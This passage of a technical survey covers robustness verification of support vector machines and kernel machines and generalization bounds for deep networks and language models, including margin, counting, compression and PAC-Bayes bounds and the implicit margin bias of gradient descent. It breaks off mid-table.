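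Rounding the weights produces a slightly different hyperplane. The theorem covers all hyperplanes, so it still applies if we measure the margin again. Grønlund and colleagues also use rounding in their proof. They project the weights at random into k dimensions and round each coordinate to a multiple of 1/√k. If the margin is large, most answers stay the same. There are only finitely many rounded classifiers, so the proof can bound the chance of a misleading training set for each one and add up these bounds.

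Proofs in this area can have gaps. A common explanation of why support vector machines work well on new inputs is that a large margin limits the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a class of classifiers can label in every possible way. But the standard theorem requires a class fixed in advance, and the margin depends on the data. Mount found that Vapnik's 1998 textbook proves the result only when the new inputs are known beforehand, and later drops this condition without justification. A measure of complexity that takes the margin into account can repair the result.

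Even a bound that holds with probability 1 − δ can fail for some training sets, and we can't tell from the weights whether a particular set was one of them. To estimate the error of one trained classifier, we can test it on new examples. By a standard inequality that Mount uses, the chance that the error rate on 10,000 new examples is at least two percentage points below the true rate is at most e⁻⁸, or about 3 in 10,000. This works for any fixed classifier, including a deep network, not just for support vector machines.

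### The exact robustness of a linear classifier

A robustness proof needs no assumption about the source of the data. The score changes by at most ‖w‖ per unit of distance, so the answer cannot change within a distance of

|w·x + b| / ‖w‖

This distance is exact because an input moved straight towards the boundary reaches it after travelling exactly that far. In the two-point example, the input (2, 1) has a score of 1.5 and lies 1.5/0.707, or about 2.12, from the nearest boundary point, (½, −½). Lipschitz bounds for deep networks are usually much looser.

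The training margin of √2 doesn't apply to new inputs. For example, the input (0.1, 0) is only 0.07 from the boundary, so a small change can reverse its classification.

If each coordinate may change separately by up to some amount, we divide the score by |w₁| + |w₂| instead of ‖w‖. At (2, 1) this gives 1.5. *Robustness Verification of Support Vector Machines* (Ranzato and Zanella, 2019) proves that interval propagation is sound and complete for linear classifiers with two classes. The verifier first has to combine the support vectors into a single w. Otherwise each input coordinate appears once per support vector, and interval propagation lets these occurrences vary independently.

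Rounding the weights has little effect on a linear classifier. If the stored weights differ from the intended ones by a vector δ, the score changes by δ·x, which is at most ‖δ‖·‖x‖ in magnitude. Rounding each weight to 32 bits makes ‖δ‖ at most 2⁻²⁴‖w‖, barring underflow and overflow. The score therefore changes by no more than it could if the input vector x were shifted by about 6 parts in 100 million of its length.

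Adding the products causes larger errors, but the bound for long sums covers them. For 784 pixels, γₙ is about 0.000047. An image with pixel values between 0 and 1 has a length of at most 28, so if b = 0, rounding in the sum reduces the guaranteed distance by at most 0.0013. A support vector machine has no later layers that could amplify the error. The guarantee becomes useless only for inputs whose distance from the boundary is very small relative to their length.

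### Verifying kernel machines

With a non-linear kernel, the score is still linear in φ(x), but φ(x) is not linear in x. In the example with the score x₁x₂, the weight vector for φ(x) has length 1/√2. At (2, 1) the score is 2, so the formula gives a distance of 2.83. But the input (2, 0) has a score of zero and is only 1 away from (2, 1). The formula measures distance between the vectors φ(x), which have more components than x, and most vectors near φ(2, 1) do not correspond to any input.

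A weaker guarantee still holds for the Gaussian kernel. Inputs at a distance ε have vectors φ(x) that are at most √(2s)·ε apart, so the answer cannot change within a distance of |score|/(‖w‖√(2s)) from an input. This bound is sound but can be far smaller than the exact distance at which the answer changes. Finding the exact distance would require minimizing a sum of Gaussian functions with positive and negative coefficients, which is generally not a convex problem.

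Ranzato and Zanella's verifier, SAVer, computes bounds on the score instead. It combines intervals with a form of zonotope that has a fixed number of error terms. Ranzato and Zanella compare intervals with the zonotope method on a classifier that has four support vectors and a quadratic kernel. At the input (5, 1), where each coordinate can change by up to 1, intervals bound the score between −9.23 and 12.74, which doesn't prove robustness because the score could have either sign. The zonotope method bounds it between 0.20 and 3.07, which proves robustness because the score stays positive. SAVer also rounds its bounds outward.

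They compared their results on the first 100 MNIST test images with published results for two neural networks, which they read off charts. The verifier for the networks was DeepPoly, which also relies on enclosures. The table shows the share of images for which each tool proved robustness when every pixel can change by up to the given amount, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Classifier | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
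|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, Gaussian kernel | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Support vector machine, degree-9 polynomial kernel | 98.9% | 97.8% | 96.7% |
| Sigmoid network, trained to resist attacks | 98% | 95% | 80% |
| Small network, ordinary training | 95% | 50% | 10% |

SAVer took at most half a second per image. The comparison does not show that the networks are less robust, because DeepPoly can fail to prove a true property. Ranzato and Zanella also found that support vector machines trained on more examples were harder to prove robust.

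The exact result for linear machines does not extend to more than two classes. Suppose a machine scores each class separately and picks the highest score. On one input, class A scores 3 and class B scores 2. On the only other possible input, A scores 1 and B scores 0.5. The machine picks A both times, but a verifier that keeps only the range of each score cannot rule out A scoring 1 while B scores 2. The machines in the MNIST experiments instead choose a class by a vote among 45 two-class classifiers, which causes a similar loss of precision.

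Liu, Gu and Qin (2023), in *Evaluating robustness of support vector machines with the Lagrangian dual approach*, rewrite a kernel machine as a small feedforward network. For a polynomial kernel, the network has one hidden unit per support vector, and the coordinates of the support vectors are the first-layer weights. Once the kernel is fixed, training chooses only the multipliers and the bias b, which belong to the last layer, so training stays convex even though the finished classifier has the form of a neural network.

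Liu and colleagues' verifier attaches a multiplier to each equation that links one layer to the next and, much like β-CROWN, adjusts the multipliers to raise a lower bound on the score. They tested two-class machines on four pairs of classes, with 100 test images for each pair. On three of the pairs, every machine classified all the test images correctly. On the fourth, shirts and coats, accuracy ranged from 86% with a linear kernel to 93% with a quadratic one. The verifier matched SAVer on linear kernels, did as well or slightly better on polynomial kernels, and proved robustness for clearly more images with the Gaussian kernel. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it has no advantage in speed and does not yet handle more than two classes.

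## Generalization bounds: from support vector machines to deep networks

Robustness proofs concern a fixed function, so similar methods work for support vector machines and deep networks. Guarantees about error on new data are harder to extend to deep networks. The strongest guarantees for support vector machines rely on knowing which weights training chooses, and no simple geometric problem describes those weights for a deep network.

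A generalization bound is a theorem that limits, with a stated probability, a model's error on new data from the same source as the training data. Most limit the gap between this error and the error on the training data. The guarantee is statistical, so a bound of 5% doesn't identify which inputs the network gets wrong, and it no longer applies if an attacker picks the inputs or the source changes after training.

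### Which architectures can learn at all

The sample complexity of an architecture is the number of training examples needed to make the generalization gap small for every choice of weights at once, with high probability and for any data distribution. It is finite exactly when the architecture's VC dimension is finite. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the architecture can label in every possible way.

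Even a classifier with one real parameter can fail this condition. Suppose the classifier outputs the sign of sin(πax) and its inputs are 1, ½, ¼ and so on. If a is a whole number plus ½, the sign at the input 1/2ʲ is minus when the 2ʲ digit of a in binary is 1, and plus when it is 0. For example, a = 5.5 is 101.1 in binary, so the signs at 1, ½ and ¼ are minus, plus and minus. We can choose the digits of a to produce any labels on any number of these inputs, so the VC dimension is infinite.

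Kratsios, Cousins and colleagues (2026) use a condition from mathematical logic to prove, in *Every Feedforward Neural Network Definable in an o-Minimal Structure*, that standard neural networks cannot do this. A structure is a collection of sets of real numbers and vectors. It contains every set that polynomial equations and inequalities can describe, and every set we can build from its members with "and", "or", "not" and "there exists". The structure is o-minimal if every set of real numbers in it consists of finitely many points and intervals. A function is definable in the structure if its graph is one of the structure's sets.

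The sets definable in Tarski's language form an o-minimal structure, which covers ReLU networks. Adding the exponential function keeps the structure o-minimal, so sigmoid, tanh and softmax layers qualify too. The theorem doesn't depend on the answer to Tarski's question about exponentials. The sine function does not qualify, because it is zero at infinitely many separate points. Transformers that mark word positions with sines still qualify, because they evaluate these sines only at a fixed, finite set of positions.

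If every layer is definable, so is the whole network as a function of its inputs and weights together. A definable family of classifiers always has a finite VC dimension. For two-class problems, it follows that the gap is at most ε for all weights at once, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of examples n satisfies

n ≥ C·(K + ln(1/δ))/ε²

Here C is a universal constant and K depends only on the architecture. The weights can be arbitrarily large. Kratsios and colleagues also prove a version for regression.

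Like Tarski's algorithm, this theorem settles a question of principle but is of little use for calculation. It gives no value for K and applies only to an architecture with a fixed size and input length. It covers a network that feeds its output back into itself only for a fixed number of steps. The theorem also concerns only the gap, which *Deep learning theory lecture notes* (Telgarsky, 2021) treats as one of three sources of error. The other two are that no weights may fit the source well, and that training may miss the weights that do. Kratsios and colleagues conclude that finite sample complexity is too common among standard architectures to explain why some work better than others.

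### Counting floating-point networks

Finite precision makes such bounds easier to prove, because a computer can store only finitely many networks. For one network chosen before seeing the data, the chance that its error on n training examples is at least ε below its true error is at most e^(−2ε²n). The same inequality bounds the error of a classifier on a test set. For M such networks, the chance that at least one has a gap this large is at most M·e^(−2ε²n).

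N weights of b bits each have at most 2^(bN) possible settings. Putting M = 2^(bN) and setting the total chance equal to δ gives

gap ≤ √((bN ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2n))

This holds with probability at least 1 − δ, however we train the network. Suppose n = 60,000, the size of the MNIST training set, and δ = 0.01. For a linear classifier with 784 weights of 16 bits, the bound is 0.27. For a network with a million weights of 32 bits, it is about 13.6. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the second bound is vacuous, meaning it is true but gives no information. To guarantee a gap of at most 0.1, we would need about 35 training examples per bit of weights, or 1.1 billion for the million-weight network.

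With a 32-bit parameter, the sine classifier has at most 2³² versions, so it can produce every possible labeling of at most 32 inputs. The counting bound also covers the program as it actually runs, including its rounding errors, because the proof doesn't depend on the formula the network computes. The bound holds for any order of operations, as long as we fix that order in advance and measure the training error with the same program.

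Bagnall and Stewart (2019), in *Certifying the True Error*, proved bounds of this kind in the proof assistant Coq, which has since been renamed Rocq. Their system, MLCert, imports networks trained with TensorFlow and generates a theorem for each one. They tested it on a classifier of handwritten digits with ten hidden ReLU units, using 240,000 training images and 40,000 test images. Each guarantee in the table fails with a probability of at most one in a billion:

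| Weights | Total size | Training accuracy | Guaranteed, from training data | Guaranteed, from test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-bit | 15,944 bits | 92.5% | 77% | 91% |
| 16-bit | 127,104 bits | 95.8% | 53% | 94% |

The network with 2-bit weights is less accurate, but its guarantee from training data is better because it has far fewer possible settings. The test images give a much better guarantee for both networks. Bagnall and Stewart argue that bounds from training data are still useful when data are too scarce to set some aside, or when developers have used the same test set so often that their networks are no longer independent of it. Coq checks the inequality, but an unverified program counts the correct answers. The proofs also take two textbook inequalities as axioms.

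MLCert handles only finite collections of networks. *A Formal Proof of PAC Learnability for Decision Stumps* (2019) uses Lean to prove learnability for a simple infinite class, functions that compare a single number with a threshold. *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (2025) covers a much more general theorem. Rademacher complexity measures how well the best function in a class can match random labels on the training inputs. If no function in the class can match them, a low training error is evidence that the network has learned a pattern that also holds for new inputs.

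### Networks that memorize random labels

Deep networks can match random labels almost perfectly. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, replaced the labels of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images with random ones and trained standard networks on them, without changing the training settings. The table shows the results without regularization, the usual measures against overfitting:

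| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1.65 million | 85.8% | 100% |
| Small AlexNet | 1.39 million | 76.1% | 99.8% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1.74 million | 52.4% | 100% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1.21 million | 50.5% | 99.3% |

All four networks classified every training image correctly when trained on true labels. When trained on random labels, they classified about 10% of the test images correctly, as expected from guessing among ten classes. Training on random labels took only a little longer. A larger network learned 95.2% of the random labels for 1.28 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes.

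A bound that depends only on the architecture and the number of examples must hold for the Inception network trained on random labels, whose generalization gap is about 90 percentage points. The same bound applies to the network trained on true labels, so it must be at least about 90 points there too, although the actual gap is only 14. No proof can therefore give a useful bound from VC dimension for these networks. Rademacher complexity doesn't give a useful bound either, because it is close to its largest possible value.

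*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that if training effectively chose from a small set of simple networks, it should have failed on random labels. Regularization does not explain the results either. It raised Inception's test accuracy on true labels from 85.8% to at most 89.3%, and the ImageNet network could still fit most random labels with regularization on.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that a network with one hidden ReLU layer and 2n + d weights can fit any n values at n distinct points in d dimensions. The first d weights project the points onto a line so that no two coincide. Suppose that three points land at 1, 2 and 3, and take

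f(x) = w₁·ReLU(x − 0.5) + w₂·ReLU(x − 1.5) + w₃·ReLU(x − 2.5)

At 1, only the first unit is on, so we can choose w₁ to give the first value. At 2, the second unit is also on, so we choose w₂ to correct the output there. This does not affect the first point, where the second unit is off. We then choose w₃ in the same way. For CIFAR-10, about 103,000 weights are enough, far fewer than any network in the table has.

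Support vector machines share this problem. With a Gaussian kernel, they can fit any labels on distinct points, so their guarantees depend on the margin or the number of support vectors. Zhang and colleagues fitted a kernel method exactly to the MNIST training labels, without regularization, and the test error was only 1.2%. Preprocessing the images lowered the error to 0.6% but increased the length of the weight vector from 220 to 390, so length alone does not predict which of the two classifiers has the lower error.

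### A margin bound for deep networks

For a deep network, the margin of a training example is the score of its correct class minus the highest other score. Margins can distinguish a network that memorized random labels from one that learned true labels, even if both have the same architecture. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, prove a bound for networks with k layers and no biases. If no input is longer than R, then with probability at least 1 − δ, all weights and all γ > 0 satisfy

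error ≤ (share of training examples with margin at most γ) + c·[R·S/(γ√n) + √(ln(1/δ)/n)]

where c stands for a constant and some logarithmic factors. The number S measures the size of the weights:

S = ‖W₁‖·…·‖Wₖ‖ · [Σᵢ (s(Wᵢ − Mᵢ)/‖Wᵢ‖)^(2/3)]^(3/2)

The first part is the product of norms from the Lipschitz bound. In the second part, s(V) is the sum of the lengths of the rows of V, and Mᵢ is a reference matrix that we choose before seeing the data. Mᵢ can be zero.

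Most terms have a counterpart in the bound R²‖w‖²/n for a hard-margin support vector machine:

| | Support vector machine | Deep network |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the inputs | R | R |
| Size of the weights | ‖w‖ | S |
| Required margin | 1 | γ |
| Training examples short of it | None | Any share, added to the bound |
| Effect of more examples | Falls as 1/n | Falls as 1/√n |

We can check the comparison by treating a linear classifier as a one-layer network with the two scores w·x and −w·x. Then S = 2‖w‖, and a score of 1 in the original classifier corresponds to γ = 2. The main term becomes R‖w‖/√n, which is the square root of the linear bound. With R = 1, ‖w‖ = 10 and 10,000 examples, the linear bound is 1%, while the main term of the deep bound is 10% even before multiplying by c. The deep bound is looser partly because it allows some training examples to fall short of the margin.

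The margin must be divided by S because doubling the weights of the last layer doubles every margin without changing any answer. S doubles as well, so the ratio S/γ stays the same. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) uses this kind of rescaling to show that a bound containing the margin alone cannot be valid.

The proof of the margin bound in effect rounds each weight matrix to a nearby one from a finite list and bounds how much the later layers can amplify the difference. It then counts the combinations of these matrices, much as the counting bound counts floating-point networks, but the size of the list depends on the norms instead of the number of bits.

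In experiments with AlexNet, Bartlett and colleagues found that margins divided by S were smallest for CIFAR-10 with random labels, larger with true labels, and largest for MNIST, which is an easier task. The bound ranks these tasks correctly, but its value is usually far too large. For the earlier example of twenty layers with norm 2, it would drop below 1 only with more than a trillion examples, even if R = γ and we ignore the other factors. The theorem also does not guarantee that training finds large margins, although gradient descent tends towards them in some settings.

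### Support vectors in a deep network

The other guarantee for support vector machines bounds the expected error by the fraction of training examples that are support vectors, regardless of the number of weights. In *Sample Compression, Support Vectors, and Generalization in Deep Learning*, Snyder and Vishwanath (2018) look for an equivalent guarantee for ReLU networks without biases. They write the output as a sum over paths from an input to the output. Each path contributes its input times the product of its weights if all the units along it are on, and zero otherwise.

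The earlier two-unit network, y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), has four paths. When both units are on, the paths contribute x₁, x₂, −x₁ and x₂, which add up to 2x₂. When only the first unit is on, the first two paths contribute x₁ + x₂. If we know which units each training example turns on, we can treat the network as a linear classifier whose weights are the path products.

Snyder and Vishwanath then assume that training finds the path products with the largest margin, as a support vector machine would. A few training examples, which they call the network's support vectors, then determine the classifier. We also have to record which units each support vector turns on, because that depends on the trained weights. This takes one bit per unit for each support vector, so with N units and s support vectors, the number of training examples needed for an error of ε is on the order of N·s/ε.

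The extra factor N makes the result much weaker than the linear one. In the paper's experiments on separating the MNIST digits 0–4 from 5–9, about 15% of the training examples were support vectors, and the share fell towards 10% as the training set grew. For a support vector machine, an average share of 10% would give a bound of 10%. For a network with 100 units, the corresponding expression is 100 × 10%, or 1,000%, ignoring the constant.

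The number of support vectors is still informative, since it rose to about 60% of the training examples when the labels were random. The assumption about training is unproven, but Snyder and Vishwanath found that changing trained networks to satisfy it hardly affected the networks' predictions.

### The limits of uniform convergence

The VC, counting and margin bounds all rely on uniform convergence, which means the gap is small for every network in some class at the same time. *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) questions whether this approach can work for deep networks, even with a better choice of class.

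Nagarajan and Kolter first trained five-layer networks on different amounts of MNIST data until each network classified 99% of its training examples with a margin of at least 10. The test error fell roughly as n^(−0.43), but the product of the norms grew about as fast as n, and the margin bound of Bartlett and colleagues grew at least as fast as n^0.68. Ten times as many examples cut the test error by almost two-thirds but made the bound almost five times larger. These networks' weights were updated after every example, and the bounds behaved better with larger batches.

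They also prove that uniform convergence fails for a simple linear classifier. Each input has two parts. The first is 2yu, where y is the label, +1 or −1, and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The second is random noise in very many dimensions, whose squared length is about 32. The weights start at zero, and training adds each of the n examples multiplied by its label. This gives weights of 2nu for the first part and the sum of the labeled noise vectors for the second.

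A positive value of y times the score means that the answer is correct. The first part always contributes 4 to this value. The noise in a new input is almost perpendicular to the noise in the weights, so its contribution is small and the classifier is nearly always right. But a training example's noise is itself part of the weights:

| Input | From the first part | From the noise, roughly | Total |
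|---|---|---|---|
| New example | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Training example | 4 | 32 | 36 |
| Training example with its noise reversed | 4 | −32 | −28 |

The classifier gets every reversed training example wrong, and the reversed data set is exactly as likely as the original because the noise is symmetric around zero. A uniform bound can exclude only a small share of all possible data sets, and it must exclude the same ones for every classifier, so at least one classifier remains along with its reversed data set. That classifier makes almost no errors on new data but gets the whole reversed set wrong, so the bound has to be close to 1. This holds even if the class contains only classifiers that training actually produces and that have very low test error.

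Nagarajan and Kolter observed the same effect in a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units, trained to distinguish points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.1. The test error fell as they added training data. But when they moved every training point to the other sphere and switched its label, the network misclassified them all.

Nagarajan and Kolter's theorem applies to bounds that limit the gap between training error and true error in both directions, as existing methods do. It might not apply to a bound that only stops the true error from exceeding the training error, but they know of no easy way to prove one. The theorem also doesn't cover training with explicit regularization. It doesn't affect the leave-one-out argument for support vector machines, which analyzes a single algorithm rather than a class of classifiers. Nagarajan and Kolter suggest looking for similar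 arguments for deep networks, based on how little the result of training changes when one example changes.

### Bounds for networks with short descriptions

The counting bound treats all networks alike, but we can improve it by favoring some of them in advance. Before seeing the training data, we choose a code that gives each network a string of bits, such that no string is the beginning of another. If a network's string has C bits, we allow its bound to fail with probability δ·2⁻ᶜ. For any such code the numbers 2⁻ᶜ add up to at most 1, so the total chance of failure is at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, every network therefore satisfies

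gap ≤ √((C ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2n))

If every network takes bN bits to describe, this is the counting bound. But a network with a million weights may have a much shorter description, for example if most of its weights are zero or if they take only a few different values.

This bound also handles random labels correctly. Describing a network that reproduces n random labels from ten classes nearly always takes at least about n·log₂10 bits, which makes the bound at least √(ln 10/2), or about 1.07, for any n. The bound is therefore vacuous for a network that has memorized random labels, but it can be small for one with the same architecture that has learned a simple rule.

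PAC-Bayes bounds extend this idea to networks with random weights. Before training, we choose a probability distribution over weights. Training produces a second distribution, usually concentrated around the trained weights, and the bound grows with the distance between the two. If small changes to the weights hardly affect the answers, the second distribution can be wide, which is like storing each weight with fewer digits. In 2017 Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy used this approach to compute non-vacuous bounds for networks with many more parameters than training examples.

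Nagarajan and Kolter object that such bounds apply to a compressed or randomized network, not to the original network that ordinary training produces. In their linear example, removing the noise from the weights gives a classifier with an excellent bound, but uniform convergence cannot transfer this bound to the original classifier.

*Bound to Disagree* (2026) transfers the bound with the help of unlabeled data. The original network can be wrong only where the simpler one, called a surrogate, is wrong or where the two disagree, so

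error of the original ≤ error of the surrogate + rate of disagreement

If the surrogate's error is at most 8% and the two networks disagree on at most 3% of inputs, the original network's error is at most 11%. We can estimate the disagreement rate from new, unlabeled inputs. This approach also works in the linear example, where the two classifiers agree on nearly all new inputs. *Bound to Disagree* obtains surrogates from sample compression, model compression and PAC-Bayes, and leaves the original network and its training unchanged.

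### Current bounds for language models

A language model with four billion 16-bit weights takes up 64 billion bits. The formula above allows a description of only about 13,000 bits for a gap of 0.1 with 456,000 examples. But if a model exists before we collect the training data, we only have to describe what further training changes.

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, apply this to Qwen3.5-4B, a model of that size. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model on tasks with answers that a program can check, such as mathematics problems. They keep the change to the model small in three steps:

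1. Train a teacher, a copy of the model with a fairly large set of adjustable weights.
2. Train a student to imitate the teacher, with only a small number of adjustable values.
3. Round each of these values to one of five levels, which takes about 2.3 bits per value.

The theorem does not restrict how they find the student, so the teacher's size does not count against the bound. Language models choose their words at random, which adds another source of error. Zhu, Alur and Kang draw the random numbers separately and treat them as part of each example, so that the answer becomes a fixed function of the prompt, these numbers and the weights. With n training prompts and r answers to each, the accuracy on new prompts is at least

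measured accuracy − (1 + 1/√r)·√((C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ))/(2n))

with probability at least 1 − δ. The term 2 ln C covers the cost of recording the length of the description. In practice they measure accuracy on a random sample of 4,096 training prompts with 64 answers each, which adds a small further penalty.

They used 439,000 to 2.5 million training examples in each of four areas: mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. With δ = 0.05, the guaranteed accuracy was 6–11% below the student's measured accuracy and 9–51% above that of the original model. The bounds therefore prove that training also improved performance on new prompts. The student kept 84–97% of the teacher's accuracy. When they instead compressed an ordinary update to the 4-billion-parameter model, the bounds were vacuous.

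These guarantees require the original model to be independent of the training prompts, which is hard to establish for public problem sets because they may have been in the model's pretraining data. A test set also gives a tighter guarantee for a fixed model. With 4,096 new prompts and δ = 0.05, the guaranteed accuracy is only 1.9 percentage points below the measured accuracy. A compression bound is mainly useful because it helps explain why learning from the training examples leads to success on new ones.

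Bounds for a whole language model are much weaker. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) counts the internal features a model uses, rather than its parameters, to bound its average loss in bits per token, where a token is a word or part of one. For GPT-2 Small, the measured loss is 7.37 bits, equivalent to guessing evenly among about 165 tokens. The bound is 14.84 bits, or about 29,000 tokens. It is non-vacuous because it is below 15.62 bits, the loss from guessing evenly among all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. With 32,000 calibration samples instead of 200,000, the bound rises to 20.11 bits and becomes vacuous. For the larger Gemma-2B, the bound is non-vacuous at both sample sizes.

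A prompt takes far fewer bits to describe than a model's weights. If we leave the model unchanged and only search for a good instruction of 100 tokens from the same vocabulary, describing the instruction takes at most about 1,560 bits. With 1,000 examples and δ = 0.01, the gap is then at most 0.74. A code that gives likely prompts shorter descriptions can tighten this bound, for example to 0.33 at 3 bits per token. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) takes this approach and uses more informative prior distributions over prompts to obtain non-vacuous bounds from small data sets.

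All of these bounds apply only to new data from the same source as the training data. Zhu and colleagues note that theirs fail when prompts in actual use come from a different source. They can give a guarantee for a new source if they have labeled examples from it that played no part in choosing the model. The description length then drops out of the formula, leaving the ordinary test-set bound.

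## Training as margin maximization and as a kernel method

The leave-one-out guarantee for support vector machines works because training always picks the hyperplane with the widest margin. Deep network training has no such rule built in. Gradient descent starts from random weights and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. In some settings this still leads to a large margin, and an extremely wide network can train exactly like a kernel machine. Theorems about these two cases are the closest link between deep networks and support vector machines, but they rest on assumptions that ordinary training only partly meets.

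### Gradient descent on separable data

Let m be a training example's label, +1 or −1, times its score. The example's logistic loss is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ), which is close to e⁻ᵐ when m is large. If a hyperplane separates the training data, scaling up its weights always lowers the loss, so no finite weights are optimal. Gradient descent therefore makes the weights grow without limit, but only their direction affects the classifier's answers.

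Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that this direction converges to that of the hard-margin support vector machine. The theorem covers linear classifiers with b = 0, any starting weights and any sufficiently small step size. Write zᵢ for an input times its label. With the loss e⁻ᵐ, gradient descent moves w in the direction

Σ e^(−w·zᵢ) zᵢ

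As w grows, the examples with the smallest margin exponentially outweigh all the others. In the long run, w is therefore a nonnegative linear combination of these examples, which is the condition that identifies the hard-margin solution.

The earlier training set, with (1, 1) and (3, 2) labeled +1 and (−1, −1) labeled −1, has hard-margin weights (½, ½). If training starts at zero and takes very small steps, w₁ − w₂ never exceeds 0.11, because only the example (3, 2) can make the two weights differ and its influence fades quickly. Meanwhile, w₁ + w₂ grows roughly as ln(4t), where t is the number of steps times the step size. At t = 1,000,000, the sum is about 15 and the direction of the weights is within 0.4 degrees of the hard-margin solution. Halving this angle requires doubling the sum, which takes until t is about four trillion.

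This slowness is typical. Soudry and colleagues show that the loss falls as 1/t, but the gap between the current margin and the largest possible one shrinks only as 1/log t. The margin can therefore keep improving long after the classifier gets every training example right. The bounds for hard-margin machines apply only to the limit of training, but we can stop at any point, measure the margin, and use the slightly weaker bounds that hold for every hyperplane.

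*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) compares this result with linear regression, where gradient descent can select the shortest weight vector among infinitely many exact fits. The outcome in regression depends on the starting weights, but *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (2018) points out that it does not for separable data. The training method still matters, and Soudry and colleagues note that Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, can lead to a different hyperplane. Adding b by giving every input an extra coordinate equal to 1 can also change the hyperplane, because gradient descent then minimizes ‖w‖² + b² instead of ‖w‖².

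### Margins in homogeneous networks

Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extended part of this result to deep networks. A network is homogeneous if, for some fixed k, multiplying all its weights by any c > 0 multiplies its output by cᵏ. A ReLU network with k layers and no biases has this property. To remove the effect of scaling up the weights, Lyu and Li study the normalized margin, the smallest margin on the training data divided by ‖w‖ᵏ, where w is now the vector of all the network's weights.

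Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, a smoothed version of the normalized margin provably never decreases once the total loss is below 1. To sketch the proof, let mᵢ be the margin of example i, ℓ = Σe^(−mᵢ) the loss, r = ‖w‖, and v the rate at which r grows.

- The loss falls at a rate equal to the squared speed of the weights, which is at least v².
- Homogeneity implies that r·v = k·Σe^(−mᵢ)mᵢ.
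- Since e^(−mᵢ) ≤ ℓ, every mᵢ is at least ln(1/ℓ), so r·v ≥ k·ℓ·ln(1/ℓ).

The growth rate of ln ln(1/ℓ) is the rate at which the loss falls, divided by ℓ·ln(1/ℓ). It is therefore at least

v² · k/(r·v) = k·v/r

which is the growth rate of k·ln r. The ratio ln(1/ℓ)/rᵏ can therefore never decrease. It differs from the normalized margin by at most ln n/rᵏ for n training examples, and this difference vanishes as the weights grow.

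Lyu and Li also prove that any direction the weights approach in the limit belongs to a stationary point of the problem

minimize ½‖w‖²  subject to  yᵢN_w(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every i

This is the hard-margin problem with a network in place of the linear score. A stationary point meets the first-order conditions for an optimum. Those conditions guarantee the best solution for a support vector machine because its problem is convex, but a network's problem usually isn't, so a stationary point may not be the best solution. The theorem also assumes that training reaches a point where every training example is classified correctly. For ReLU networks it covers only gradient flow, because the version for steps of ordinary size requires a network that depends smoothly on its weights.

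In their experiments, Lyu and Li trained an MNIST classifier far longer than anyone normally would. An epoch is one pass through the training data:

| Epochs | Training loss | Normalized margin | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.00006 | 99.3% |
| 107 | 10⁻²⁰ | 0.00013 | 99.3% |
| 935 | 10⁻¹²⁰ | 0.00046 | 99.2% |
| 10,000 | 10⁻⁸⁸² | 0.00118 | 99.1% |

The normalized margin grew about twentyfold, as the theorem predicts. Test accuracy fell slightly, although margin bounds would suggest an improvement. The longer-trained networks were somewhat more robust in tests that searched for damaging changes to the images.

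### When the margin is not the largest possible

Gradient flow can stop at a margin that a small change to the weights would improve. Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2021), in *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks*, prove this with two training examples, (1, ¼) and (−1, ¼), both labeled +1, and a network with two hidden ReLU units and no biases. Suppose the first unit starts active on both examples, with a positive output weight, and the second starts inactive on both. The second unit then has no effect on the loss, so training never changes it. The first unit must classify both examples alone, and after rescaling, its weights approach (0, 2) with an output weight of 2. The sum of the squared weights is then 8.

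This is not even a local optimum. Tilting the first unit's weights to (a, 2 − 4a), for a small a > 0, reduces the total squared length by almost 16a. The first example keeps its margin of 1, but the second falls short by 4a. The second unit can make up the difference with small weights whose squared lengths add up to about 7.8a, so the total still falls. The best solution uses one unit for each example and has a squared length of about 3.9, so its normalized margin is twice as large.

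If the weights start in random directions, this happens in about 0.6% of runs. The gap between the margin that training reaches and the best one can be arbitrarily large if the two inputs point in nearly opposite directions. Fully connected networks without activation functions do reach the largest margin, at any depth. Two-layer ReLU networks without shared weights reach at least a local optimum if, in the limit, no hidden unit receives an input of exactly zero on any training example. For deeper networks, that condition does not guarantee a local optimum.

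### A large margin without robustness

For a linear classifier, the normalized margin is the distance from the boundary to the nearest training example, but for a network it measures how small the weights can be. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) shows that keeping the weights small can conflict with keeping the boundary far from the training examples.

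Their simplest example has d inputs, each with the value √d in one coordinate and 0 in all others. Half have the label +1 and half −1. Both of the following networks have one hidden ReLU unit per training example, and the unit's output weight is the example's label yⱼ:

| | Weights of unit j | Bias | Margin on every example | Change in the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust network | 2xⱼ/d | −1 | 1 | No change shorter than √d/2 alters the answer |
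| Network with smaller weights | xⱼ/d | 0 | 1 | A change of length 2√2 can reverse it |

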